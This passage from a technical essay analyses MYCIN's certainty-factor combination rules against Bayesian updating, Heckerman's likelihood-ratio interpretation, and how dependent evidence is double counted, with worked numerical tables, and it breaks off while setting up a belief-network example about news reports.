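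It is even worse to assume that two findings are independent among the sick, among the healthy and in the whole population. As the earlier count of 1,000 patients showed, two findings that a disease makes more common tend to occur together in the whole population. If they are independent within both groups, this association disappears only when one of them is equally common in the sick and the healthy, which makes that finding useless for diagnosis.

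### Two supporting findings

Under the weaker and more usual assumption of conditional independence, one can work out exactly how far the parallel rule departs from Bayesian updating.

For a supporting finding, the definition implies that 1 - CF equals P(not-h | e) / P(not-h). The parallel rule multiplies these quantities for the two findings. Multiplying the product by P(not-h) turns it back into a probability:

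rule's P(not-h) = P(not-h | e1) × P(not-h | e2) / P(not-h)

Bayesian updating with conditional independence starts from two expressions, one for each possibility:

for h: P(h | e1) × P(h | e2) / P(h)

for not-h: P(not-h | e1) × P(not-h | e2) / P(not-h)

The expression for not-h is exactly the rule's answer. But the two expressions do not add up to 1, and Bayesian updating divides each of them by their sum. Call this sum the normaliser, N. If the first finding alone raises the probability of *h* by *a*, and the second alone raises it by *b*, then

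N = (P(h) + a)(P(h) + b) / P(h) + (P(not-h) - a)(P(not-h) - b) / P(not-h)

Multiplying out the brackets, the terms in *a* alone and *b* alone cancel, and what remains is

N = 1 + ab / (P(h) × P(not-h))

Since *a* and *b* are both positive, N is greater than 1. Bayesian updating therefore gives not-*h* a lower probability, and *h* a higher one, than the parallel rule does. The parallel rule understates the evidence unless one finding is already conclusive.

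The size of the error depends heavily on the prior, as three cases show. In each case the two findings are equally strong.

| Prior | Posterior after either finding alone | N | Both findings, parallel rule | Both findings, Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.920 | 0.941 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.688 | 0.800 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 25.3 | 0.747 | 0.990 |

The gap hardly matters at a prior of 0.5, but at a prior of 0.01 the rule gives a one in four chance that the hypothesis is false, when the correct figure is one in a hundred. The rule therefore understates strong evidence about improbable hypotheses the most, and the presence of a particular organism in a blood culture is often improbable before anyone has examined the culture.

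N is the number of patients who show both findings divided by the number who would if the findings were unrelated in the whole population. The middle row of the table is the earlier example of 1,000 patients, in which 160 had both findings and about 102 would have had both by chance, so N is 1.56. The parallel rule leaves out this extra overlap, and setting N to 1 amounts to Adams's assumption that the findings are independent in the whole population.

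The parallel rule also understates the evidence when both findings count against the hypothesis. Both changes in probability are negative, so their product is still positive and N is still greater than 1. If each of two findings alone would lower a probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the parallel rule gives 0.08 for both together, while Bayesian updating gives 0.059.

Further supporting findings make N larger, which bears on a complaint from within the MYCIN group. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* lists as a limitation that certainty factors approach 1 rapidly even when the individual rules are weak, and suggests that some fields might need damping factors. But rapid convergence isn't necessarily overstatement. For example, if ten conditionally independent findings each have a correct factor of 0.2 at a prior of 0.5, the parallel rule gives a combined factor of 0.893 and a posterior of 0.946.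 Each finding has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so Bayesian updating multiplies the odds by about 58 and gives a posterior of 0.983. Damping would lower the parallel rule's posterior, which is already too low. It might help if the findings partly repeated one another, but a general damping factor is a crude correction for that failure of conditional independence.

### Evidence on both sides

When one finding supports a hypothesis and another counts against it, the parallel rule's result can be too high or too low. The next table uses factors of 0.7 and -0.5 again, with three different priors. MYCIN's original subtraction combines the factors into 0.2, and van Melle's revision combines them into 0.4. The Bayesian column assumes conditional independence.

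| Prior | Original formula | Revised formula | Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The revised formula understates the net evidence at a prior of 0.1 and overstates it very slightly at 0.4. At a prior of 0.9, both formulas raise the probability when they should lower it.

This happens because positive and negative factors are measured on different scales. A positive factor is a fraction of the distance from the prior up to 1, and a negative factor is a fraction of the distance down to 0. At a prior of 0.9, a factor of 0.7 means a rise to only 0.97, which takes a likelihood ratio of 3.6. A factor of -0.5 means a fall to 0.45, which takes a likelihood ratio of 1/11. The contrary evidence is much stronger, but its factor is smaller in magnitude. At a prior of 0.1, the imbalance is reversed.

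The parallel rule also makes factors of 0.5 and -0.5 cancel. Under the 1975 definition, they should cancel only when the prior is 0.5. With a prior of 0.1, the supporting finding would raise the probability to 0.55 and the contrary one would lower it to 0.05. Together they should raise it to about 0.37, but the rule leaves it at 0.1.

Van Melle's revision does better than plain subtraction at the two lower priors in the table, and slightly worse at 0.9. Since MYCIN's main hypotheses were organisms with low priors, the change probably brought the program closer to Bayesian updating in its most important cases, although the team made the change for other reasons.

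### Entering the posterior instead of the increment

These calculations all assume that the expert supplies the certainty factor as defined. Suppose the expert instead estimates how likely the disease is in a patient with the finding, and the rule uses that estimate as its certainty factor. The estimate is a posterior probability, so it already includes the prior, but the program treats it as a change to the prior.

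If the prior is 0.5 and each of three conditionally independent findings raises the probability to 0.6 by itself, the correct certainty factor for each finding is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

| Method | Combined factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel rule with the correct factor, 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.744 |
| Bayesian updating | (none needed) | 0.771 |
| Parallel rule with the posterior, 0.6, as the factor | 0.936 | 0.968 |

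The parallel rule falls a little short of the Bayesian answer when it is given the correct certainty factor. If the posterior is used in place of the factor, the same rule turns an even chance into near certainty after three weak findings. The overstatement therefore comes entirely from using the posterior as the input.

A single finding is enough to cause this error. If *p* is the prior and *q* is the correct posterior, entering *q* as a certainty factor produces p + q(1 - p), which is too high by p(1 - q). With a prior of 0.5 and a correct posterior of 0.6, the result is 0.8. The mistake can also reverse the direction of the evidence. If a finding should lower a probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and the expert enters 0.6, the program treats the finding as support and raises the probability to 0.92.

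The excess is proportional to the prior, so the mistake matters little when the prior is small. Horvitz and Heckerman quote Shortliffe and Buchanan's observation in the 1975 paper that, for a small prior, the factor for supporting evidence approximately equals the posterior. The MYCIN team defended its neglect of priors partly on this ground. When many hypotheses compete and there is no other information, each has a small prior. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Buchanan and Shortliffe call the assumption of small priors reasonable for the identity of an organism, but they concede that MYCIN used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must have a prior of at least 0.5.

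The parallel rule also understates the most when the prior is small, so the two errors act in opposite directions. The table below shows the result for two conditionally independent findings, each of which alone gives a posterior of 0.5.

| Prior | Bayes | Parallel rule, correct factors | Parallel rule, posteriors entered as factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
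| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

At a prior of 0.2, the errors happen to cancel exactly. At lower priors the program understates the evidence even when the expert makes the mistake, and at higher priors it overstates the evidence. So a critic who tests MYCIN's arithmetic on an even-odds question and a defender who tests it on a rare organism could reach opposite conclusions from the same rule and the same kind of expert.

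Some evidence suggests that experts did supply posteriors. Horvitz and Heckerman report that the people building MYCIN elicited absolute quantities instead of changes in belief, and attribute this to the small-prior approximation. Their source is a personal communication from L. Fagan, and they do not say how many rules were affected. They add that the approximation cannot hold once evidence begins to accumulate. A posterior depends on everything observed so far, but a modular factor must not, so if one number had to be both, no evidence could ever change any probability.

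They find the same mistake in INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine. Its experts gave each link between a finding and a disease an "evoking strength" from 0 to 5, where 1 meant the disease was a rare cause of the finding and 5 meant the finding established the disease. The experts were asked how strongly one should consider the diagnosis in a patient with this finding, which is close to asking for a posterior probability. The program then added the strengths as if each were a separate increment.

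People can judge the increment when asked to. Crupi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 26 participants and two urns, one holding 30 black and 10 white balls and the other 15 black and 25 white. An experimenter chose an urn at random, out of sight, and drew ten balls without replacing them. After each draw, the participants judged how much it affected the hypothesis that a given urn was in use. Their judgments had an average correlation of about 0.76 with measure Z for one urn and 0.78 for the other. The correlations were almost as high for the rescaled likelihood ratio (0.74 and 0.75) and much lower for the posterior probability (0.49 and 0.51). Urns with known contents are far simpler than infections, and the participants were not physicians writing rules. But they were asked about the effect of the evidence, whereas INTERNIST-1's experts were asked how seriously to take the diagnosis.

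## Certainty factors as rescaled likelihood ratios

The parallel rule does follow from a probabilistic definition, though not the 1975 one. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, David Heckerman dropped Shortliffe and Buchanan's definition and looked for probabilistic quantities with the properties they wanted combined certainty factors to have. He found that all of them are likelihood ratios, rescaled to run from -1 to 1. On one of these scales, van Melle's revised rule gives the same answers as Bayesian updating, as long as the evidence is conditionally independent.

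### The properties and what satisfies them

Heckerman requires the following of parallel combination:

- The factor for a finding is modular, so it does not depend on what other evidence is already in.
- Neither the order nor the grouping of the findings affects the result.
- If one finding has a higher factor than another, it still gives the higher result after each is combined with the same third finding.
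- A factor of 0 leaves the other factor unchanged.
- Two factors of equal size and opposite sign cancel.
- A factor of 1 or -1 fixes the result, and 1 combined with -1 has no defined result.

Cancellation followed from Shortliffe and Buchanan's rule, but Heckerman made it a requirement. He also required the factor to be a smooth function of the prior and posterior probabilities. For a given prior, a higher factor must mean a higher posterior, and only proof and disproof may have factors of 1 and -1, respectively.

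The 1975 definition fails these tests because it measures rises and falls on different scales. Heckerman avoids this asymmetry by using the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 - p)), which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. On this scale, the distance from the prior to the posterior is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the distances for conditionally independent findings add up.

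The last step maps the distance back into the range from -1 to 1. Any function will do if it always increases, treats gains and losses alike, and reaches 1 only at an infinite distance. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, so a certainty factor has infinitely many acceptable definitions. Heckerman also proves the converse, that any quantity with all the required properties is a rescaled likelihood ratio. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, he reaches the same conclusion for measures of change in belief generally.

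Crupi, Chater and Tentori (2012), in *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*, point out a gap in this later proof. It assumes that probabilities vary continuously, so strictly speaking it does not cover a case as simple as an urn with known contents. They close the gap with a new proof from three weaker assumptions:

- The measure depends only on the probabilities of the hypothesis, the evidence and the two together.
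- For any one hypothesis, evidence that leads to a higher posterior gets a higher score.
- Evidence that is already in does not change the score of a conditionally independent finding.

Only increasing functions of the likelihood ratio satisfy all three. Modularity alone is not enough, because the philosopher Robert Nozick's measure, P(e | h) - P(e | not-h), is modular but can rank weaker evidence higher. It gives 0.4 to a finding that occurs 90% of the time when h is true and 50% when h is false, but only 0.29 to one with rates of 30% and 1%, even though the likelihood ratios are 1.8 and 30.

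### The scale on which MYCIN's rule is exact

Let L be the likelihood ratio of a finding. Heckerman gives the scale that fits MYCIN's revised parallel rule:

CF = 1 - 1/L if L is at least 1

CF = L - 1 if L is less than 1

A likelihood ratio of 4 becomes a certainty factor of 0.75, and a ratio of 1/4 becomes -0.75. The likelihood ratio L equals 1/(1 - CF) for a positive certainty factor and 1 + CF for a negative one. These are the same multipliers used earlier to explain why the order of MYCIN's rules does not matter.

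Bayesian updating multiplies the likelihood ratios of conditionally independent findings. The parallel rule is therefore correct if it combines *x* and *y*, the factors for L1 and L2, into the factor for L1 × L2.

If both findings support the hypothesis, then 1 - x = 1/L1 and 1 - y = 1/L2, so

x + y - xy = 1 - (1 - x)(1 - y) = 1 - 1/(L1 × L2)

If both count against it, then 1 + x = L1 and 1 + y = L2, so

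x + y + xy = (1 + x)(1 + y) - 1 = L1 × L2 - 1

If the first finding supports the hypothesis and the second counts against it, then x = 1 - 1/L1 and y = L2 - 1, so the numerator of the rule is L2 - 1/L1. The denominator depends on which finding is stronger. When the support is stronger, the smaller of the two sizes is 1 - L2. The denominator is then L2, and the result is

(L2 - 1/L1) / L2 = 1 - 1/(L1 × L2)

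When the contrary finding is stronger, the smaller size is 1 - 1/L1. The denominator is then 1/L1, and the result is

(L2 - 1/L1) / (1/L1) = L1 × L2 - 1

In every case the result is the factor for the product of the likelihood ratios, so the rule matches Bayesian updating exactly. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.2, each of two findings had a likelihood ratio of 4. Each therefore has a factor of 0.75, and the rule combines the two into 0.9375. That factor corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the probability to the correct value of 0.8. Under the 1975 definition, the same rule gave a probability of 0.688 for the same evidence.

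When evidence is mixed, the combining rule agrees exactly with Bayes' theorem only if it includes van Melle's division. In the case that prompted his change, the supporting factor of 0.999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and the contrary factor of -0.8 to a ratio of 0.2. The product of these ratios is 200, which corresponds exactly to the revised formula's result of 0.995. The original formula gave 0.199, which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.25.

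Schocken and Kleindorfer (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence Dialects of the Bayesian Belief Revision Language*, doubt that the rule for mixed evidence makes sense. In their example, two suspects in a shooting both stand to inherit from the victim, which gives Sue Ellen a factor of 0.8 and Cliff a factor of 0.9. Detectives then learn that the victim owed Cliff money that Cliff would lose if the victim died, which gives him a factor of -0.5. The rule lowers Cliff's factor to 0.8, the same as Sue Ellen's, which they consider a fault. But if the factors are rescaled likelihood ratios, the tie is correct. Sue Ellen's 0.8 stands for a ratio of 5, and Cliff's two factors stand for 10 and 0.5, whose product is also 5. The tie looks odd only if -0.5 is read as stronger evidence than a halving of the odds.

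### Why the scale matters to the expert

Heckerman preferred a different scale, (L - 1)/(L + 1), because it is easier to work with. Its combination rule is (x + y)/(1 + xy). Richard Duda, one of the designers of the geological expert system PROSPECTOR, had already noticed that this rule resembles MYCIN's, and he regarded it as an approximation. Heckerman argued that neither rule is better, since both have the required properties.

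He also says that the two rules differ by no more than a few percent when one of the factors is 0.5. The difference can be somewhat larger, since 0.5 and -0.75 combine to -0.5 under MYCIN's rule and -0.4 under the other. More importantly, a factor of 0.5 represents a different strength of evidence on each scale. The table adds another of Heckerman's scales, which takes the cube root of ln L before mapping it to a value between -1 and 1.

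| Scale | Likelihood ratio for a factor of 0.5 | Two factors of 0.5 combined | Likelihood ratio for the combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's | 2 | 0.75 | 4 |
| (L - 1)/(L + 1) | 3 | 0.80 | 9 |
| Cube root | 3.8 | 0.60 | 14.2 |

All three rows agree with Bayes' theorem. The cube-root scale gives the lowest combined factor for the strongest evidence, so a factor that climbs slowly towards 1 is not necessarily more cautious. Heckerman suggests that Shortliffe and Buchanan may have had a scale like this in mind when they worried that certainty factors approached 1 too quickly.

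An expert therefore needs to know which scale the program uses. While building early versions of MYCIN, the team asked experts questions such as "How strongly does E confirm H?", which does not specify the scale. Heckerman proposes two more precise methods. One is to ask how common the finding is among patients with and without the disease, and calculate the factor from the two rates. The other is to ask the expert to assume the disease has a prior probability of 0.5 and estimate its probability after the finding. An answer of 0.8 means a likelihood ratio of 4, which is a factor of 0.75 on MYCIN's scale and 0.6 on Heckerman's.

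An expert who thinks of real patients instead of this imaginary one can enter a badly wrong factor. If a finding raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.5, its likelihood ratio is 99 and its factor on MYCIN's scale is 0.99. An expert who enters the posterior, 0.5, implies a ratio of only 2. Under the 1975 definition, 0.5 would have been almost exactly right. The MYCIN team argued that a factor is close to the posterior when the prior is small, but this argument fails for rescaled likelihood ratios.

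The likelihood-ratio reading lets hospitals use the same factor even if the disease is more common in some than in others. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 6 has a factor of 0.83 whether one patient in five has the disease or one in twenty. Under the 1975 definition, the factor is 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

### The conditions for exact agreement

The findings must be conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz therefore class the reformulated model as a special case of probability theory with built-in independence assumptions. They still expect many probabilists to reject it, because the assumptions may be false and users of the method cannot relax them.

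Schocken and Kleindorfer point out that agreement for a given pair of findings requires slightly less than conditional independence. The combined likelihood ratio only has to equal the product of the separate ones, which can happen even when the findings are related. Suppose each finding occurs in 40% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, and the two occur together in 32% and 2%, respectively. In each group, they occur together twice as often as independent findings would, so the excess cancels and the combined ratio is 16, or 4 × 4.

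But the cancellation fails for a patient who has one finding and lacks the other. That combination occurs in 8% of each group, so the correct ratio is 1, but multiplication gives about 2.7. Heckerman shows that if the method has to work for absent findings as well as present ones, every useful finding must be fully conditionally independent of the rest.

He also limits his analysis to tree-shaped rule networks, in which only one path connects any two propositions. If two paths connected an observation to a hypothesis, the parallel rule would treat the observation's two contributions as separate evidence. MYCIN's network was not a tree, and the program used additional procedures to handle multiple paths.

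A harder restriction applies when exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true, as when identifying an organism. Suppose three organisms, A, B and C, are equally common. Each of two findings occurs in 80% of patients with A, 80% of patients with B and 20% of patients with C, and the findings are independent within each of these groups. Among patients without A, half have B and half have C, so each finding occurs in 50% of them. The likelihood ratio for A is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which gives a certainty factor of 0.375.

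The parallel rule combines two such factors into 0.609, which raises the probability of A from one third to 0.56. Among 300 patients, both findings occur in 64 with A, 64 with B and 4 with C, so the correct probability of A is 64/132, or 0.48, and the rule overstates the evidence. It also gives 0.56 for B, although the two organisms are mutually exclusive and cannot both have a probability above one half.

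The rule fails because "not A" covers two groups of patients, those with B and those with C. A patient without A who has one of the findings probably has B, and therefore probably has the other finding too. The findings are independent within each group, but not in the two groups combined.

Heckerman's proof uses evidence that rules out one of the alternatives. Once C is ruled out, "not A" means B, and once B is ruled out, it means C. If a finding has the same probability given "not A" in both cases, it must be equally common with B and with C. The same reasoning applies to "not B", so the finding must be equally common with all three organisms and can't help tell them apart.

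With three or more exclusive hypotheses, the parallel rule therefore needs stronger assumptions than "idiot Bayes", which requires the evidence to be independent only given each hypothesis. Heckerman gives the example of identifying an aircraft from its speed, fuselage size and heat plume. These clues might well be independent given each type of aircraft, but they cannot also be independent given only that the aircraft is not of a particular type.

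### Reading a certainty factor as a probability

Even when every condition holds, a certainty factor describes only the change that the evidence brings about. A user who reads it as the probability of the hypothesis ignores the prior. A factor of 0.9 stands for a likelihood ratio of 10, which leads to very different posteriors:

| Prior | Posterior after a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.092 |
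| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

Reading a certainty factor of 0.9 as the posterior probability overstates that probability nearly tenfold if the prior was 0.01. If the prior was 0.9, the same reading understates the evidence, because the probability seems not to have changed. The misreading can even make weak supporting evidence seem to count against a hypothesis. A factor of 0.3 raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.59, but a user who takes 0.3 as the new probability will think the hypothesis has become less likely.

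The posterior also depends on how the certainty factor is defined. The streptococcus example ended with a factor of 0.623. With a prior of 0.1, this gives a posterior of 0.66 under the 1975 definition but only 0.23 if the factor is a rescaled likelihood ratio.

Henrion illustrates the neglect of priors with a story about a blood test. James tests positive for syphilis, and his physician concludes from the test's 1% false positive rate that James has a 99% chance of having the disease. James's fiancée, a Bayesian statistician, finds out that only about 1 in 10,000 men of his background has syphilis and calculates that his chance is about 1%.

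Henrion does not say how often the test detects the disease. If it always does, then among a million such men it correctly identifies the 100 who have syphilis and wrongly flags 9,999 who do not, so about 1% of the positive results are correct. The likelihood ratio is 100, and the certainty factor is 1 - 1/100, or 0.99, which is the number the physician gave. It correctly describes the strength of the test result, but the physician mistakenly presents it as the probability that James is ill.

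Henrion argues that in MYCIN, ignoring priors is equivalent to assuming they are equal. In the blood test example, the physician's answer would be right if half of all men like James had syphilis. Henrion says that assuming equal priors is occasionally appropriate but more often discards important information about how common each possibility is.

The MYCIN team's defence, that competing organisms all have small priors, helps when comparing organisms. If the priors are also similar, the organism with the highest factor has the highest posterior, provided the factors themselves are correct. But small priors make it more misleading to read a factor as a probability. If 50 organisms each have a prior of 0.02, a factor of 0.9 raises the probability of one of them to only 0.17.

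The defence does not cover yes-no questions, as Buchanan and Shortliffe concede in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 5% of patients, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of "yes". The certainty factors are 0.75 for "yes" and -0.75 for "no", yet "no" still has a probability of 0.83.

The parallel rule could have taken priors into account without any change to its formula, by starting every hypothesis at even odds and entering the prior as one more certainty factor. A prior of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99, which gives a factor of -0.99. Combining this with evidence of 0.9 gives -0.90, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.092. Experts would have had to supply one extra number per hypothesis, and the 0.2 threshold would also have needed to change. With the prior included, a factor of 0.2 means a probability of 0.56, so MYCIN would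 have ignored any organism less likely than that, including dangerous ones that a physician would want to treat at much lower odds.

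## Evidence that is not independent

The parallel rule treats every certainty factor as new evidence, so if two rules respond to the same underlying fact, the program counts that fact twice. This is the most obvious way certainty factors overstate evidence. The double counting is easiest to see when the factors are rescaled likelihood ratios, because the parallel rule is then exact for conditionally independent findings and any error comes from dependence between them.

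### One fact counted twice

Take the earlier case of a laboratory result entered twice. With a likelihood ratio of 4, each entry has a factor of 0.75, and the parallel rule gives

0.75 + 0.75 - 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.9375

The correct factor is still 0.75, which raises a prior of 0.2 to a posterior of 0.5. Counting the evidence twice raises it to 0.8. A third copy would bring the factor to 0.984 and the posterior to 0.94.

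Double counting also overstates the evidence under the 1975 definition. The rule gives a posterior of 0.69 for two such findings, which is too low if they are conditionally independent but too high if the second only repeats the first.

The rules themselves can also contain duplicates. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on cancer treatment. The program tabulated the possible combinations of conditions and looked for rules that duplicated or contradicted one another. ONCOCIN did not use certainty factors, and it stopped trying rules for a conclusion once one had succeeded, so a duplicate did little harm unless someone later changed one copy but not the other. Suwa and colleagues warn that in a system with certainty factors, duplicate rules count the same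 evidence twice and wrongly increase the weight of the conclusion.

Double counting is subtler when one rule is a narrower version of another. Suppose a rash supports a disease with a factor of 0.5, and a second rule says that a rash with fever supports it with a factor of 0.7. A patient with both symptoms triggers both rules, which combine to give 0.85. If the expert meant 0.7 as the total for the two symptoms, the second rule should have a factor of only 0.4. Experts sometimes write such pairs on purpose, so that the narrower rule adds a little to the broader one, and Suwa and colleagues therefore want the expert to decide which pairs are mistakes. Such a checker compares the conditions of rules, so it cannot detect that two findings with different names have the same cause.

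### Findings that partly overlap

Most related findings are neither independent nor identical. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have a disease. As in the earlier example, each of two findings occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, but the two now tend to occur together within each group. The last column is for a program that has a rule of 0.75 for each finding and a rule of -0.75 for its absence.

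| Findings present | With the disease | Without the disease | Correct probability | Parallel rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 144 | 96 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| First only | 16 | 64 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second only | 16 | 64 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 24 | 576 | 0.04 | 0.015 |

The rule overstates the evidence when the findings agree, in either direction. Of the 160 patients with the disease and the first finding, 144 (90%) also have the second. Of the 160 with the first finding but not the disease, 96 (60%) have the second. Once the first finding is known, the second therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should have a factor of 0.33 instead of 0.75. Combining 0.75 with 0.33 gives 0.83, which leads to the correct probability of 0.60.

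According to Heckerman, the certainty-factor model overcounts positively correlated evidence and undercounts negatively correlated evidence. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1980s paper (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), illustrates the undercounting with two urns. One holds one white ball and two black ones, and the other holds two white balls and one black one. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls without putting them back. The first black ball has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the first urn, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.5. A second black ball proves that the balls came from the first urn, because the other urn has only one black ball. But the parallel rule combines the two factors of 0.5 into 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.8.

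Heckerman's generalisation needs a qualification, because positive correlation can also make the parallel rule understate evidence. Suppose each of two symptoms occurs in 40% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. The disease tends to produce them together, so both occur in 30% of patients with it. In everyone else they coincide only by chance, in 1%. The two symptoms together have a likelihood ratio of 30, but the parallel rule gives 16. Overstatement requires the association to be stronger among patients without the disease than among those with it. Exact copies of a supporting finding always meet this condition, but the symptoms of a syndrome, which occur together because of the disease, may not.

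### Totals that approach 1

According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Mitch Model, who was looking into certainty factors for another program, first pointed out the limitation that totals approach 1 quickly. The table gives the totals for rules of 0.1 and 0.3.

| Factor of each rule | 2 rules | 5 rules | 10 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

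These totals are correct for conditionally independent findings, but if the ten rules of 0.3 all detect the same fact, the right total is 0.3. The program gives 0.97 in both cases because it has only the factors to work with.

Buchanan and Shortliffe say that PROSPECTOR avoids the problem because its likelihood ratios have no upper limit. Removing the limit does prevent values from crowding near 1, but it does not prevent double counting. If a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.43, equivalent to a certainty factor of 0.3, is counted ten times, the combined ratio is still about 35.

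The number of rules also depends on how an expert divides up the knowledge, so splitting an "or" condition into separate rules can change the result. In the earlier example, three rules with factors of 0.5 gave 0.875 when all their conditions were certain, while a single "or" rule gave 0.5. The single rule's factor measures how strongly knowing that at least one condition holds supports the conclusion, so a second true condition adds nothing. Separate rules count each true condition as further evidence, even if the conditions are three signs of one process and the second and third mostly repeat the first.

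Among the 1,000 patients, at least one finding is present in 176 of the 200 with the disease and 224 of the 800 without it, so a correct "or" rule has a likelihood ratio of 3.14 and a factor of 0.68. The next table shows how much its results differ from those of two separate rules with factors of 0.75 each, this time with no rules for absent findings.

| Patient | Correct probability | Two separate rules | One "or" rule |
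|---|---|---|---|
| Has both findings | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Has one and lacks the other | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Splitting the condition overstates the evidence for both patients. The "or" rule avoids double counting, but it treats one finding the same as two, so it understates the evidence for the first patient and overstates it for the second.

Buchanan and Shortliffe mention that a rule writer could adjust the factors until the two forms agreed, but they did not expect anyone to do so and doubted the difference would matter much in practice. The adjustment would work for only one kind of patient. Three rules need factors of about 0.21 each to reach a total of 0.5, so a patient who meets just one of the three conditions would get 0.21.

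### Many news reports and one telephone call

Henrion illustrates dependent evidence with the Chernobyl nuclear accident. A listener hears on the radio that the release of radioactive material may already have killed several thousand people. The listener doubts it at first, but becomes more confident after similar reports from other radio stations, television and newspapers. A couple of days later, the listener learns that every report came from the same wire-service story, which relied on one unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow, and becomes much less confident.

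Henrion says most people can reason this way without knowing the terminology, but none of the better-known methods for uncertain inference in expert systems could distinguish independent sources from correlated ones. If each news outlet had its own rule, MYCIN's arithmetic would give the same total before and after the discovery.

Adding a rule for the discovery does not solve the problem, because the right factor depends on how many reports have come in. Suppose each report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and simply repeats the interview. After two reports, the combined ratio is 16 when it should be 4, and correcting it takes a factor of -0.75. After three reports, the ratio is 64, and the factor has to be -0.94. After only one report, no correction is needed, and a negative factor would wrongly count the discovery as evidence against the deaths.

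Rules can represent a shared source if the expert knows about it in advance. Each report can support the proposition that someone made the claim in an interview, and one further rule can lead from the interview to the deaths. The factor for the interview cannot exceed 1 however many reports arrive, so the reports cannot contribute more than the factor of that last rule. Heckerman credits the certainty-factor model with this. In his main example, Mr. Holmes gets calls from two neighbours who say they can hear his burglar alarm. The rules lead from each call to the alarm and from the alarm to a burglary. "Idiot Bayes" would treat the calls as independent evidence of a burglary, even though both depend on the alarm.

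But the listener in Henrion's example did not know about the interview at first. An expert who writes the rules beforehand has to arrange them for either separate sources or a shared source, and the program cannot switch arrangements when later information shows which is correct.

### What separate rules cannot express

Heckerman and Horvitz trace the difficulty to two meanings of the claim that rules are modular: that the program will still run after a programmer adds or deletes a rule, and that the remaining rules will still be true. Rules that hold with certainty are modular in both senses. For example, parallel lines do not intersect, and no other rule will change that. Uncertain rules are modular only in the first sense, because the correct strength of a rule usually depends on what other evidence is known, and a fixed certainty factor cannot reflect that.

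Rules with fixed certainty factors also cannot represent how one cause can explain away another. Mr. Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm. If he then hears about an earthquake on the radio, he should be more confident that the alarm sounded but less confident that there was a burglary, because the earthquake would account for the alarm.

The rules do the opposite and raise the certainty factor for a burglary when an earthquake is reported. In Heckerman's version, one neighbour's call supports the alarm with a factor of 0.5 and the other's with 0.9, which combine into 0.95. The rule from the alarm to a burglary has a factor of 0.99, so the calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.94. The newscast supports an earthquake with a factor of 0.9998, and an earthquake supports the alarm with a factor of 0.96. The newscast therefore raises the factor for the alarm to 0.998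 and the factor for a burglary to 0.99.

Heckerman points out that the obvious repair, a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary with a factor of, say, -0.7, would also apply if nobody had called. A radio report of an earthquake would then lower belief in a burglary on an ordinary day, when the two are unrelated.

One can get the right behaviour by writing a rule for each combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, do this for a simpler version with one call:

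| Observations | Factor for a burglary |
|---|---|
| Call, no earthquake announcement | 0.8 |
| Call and earthquake announcement | 0.1 |
| No call, earthquake announcement | -0.01 |
| No call, no earthquake announcement | -0.05 |

Four rules are manageable, but the number grows exponentially. If the radio announcement is garbled and Mr. Holmes has to infer the earthquake from ten small clues, the clues alone have 1,024 combinations. The rules also no longer show why the factors differ, because they leave out the fact that burglaries and earthquakes both set off alarms.

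The same structure is common in medicine. Henrion discusses a rule that a petechial rash (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin) suggests infection with *Neisseria* bacteria if the patient does not have leukemia. Leukemia can also cause the rash, so a system that also diagnosed leukemia would need a second rule that the rash suggests leukemia if the patient does not have a *Neisseria* infection. Each rule depends on the other's conclusion, and the result may depend on the order in which the evidence arrives.

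### A belief network for the news reports

A belief network has a node for each proposition and arrows that show which propositions depend directly on which. In the news example, an arrow runs from the deaths to the interview, and an arrow runs from the interview to each report. No arrow runs directly from the deaths to a report, because the outlets know only what the interviewee told them.

Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

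- Thousands of people have died with a prior probability of 0.2.
- The person interviewed claims that thousands have died with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false.
- Each outlet reports the deaths with probability 0.9 if the person made the claim and 0.1 otherwise. Given what the person said, the outlets act independently.

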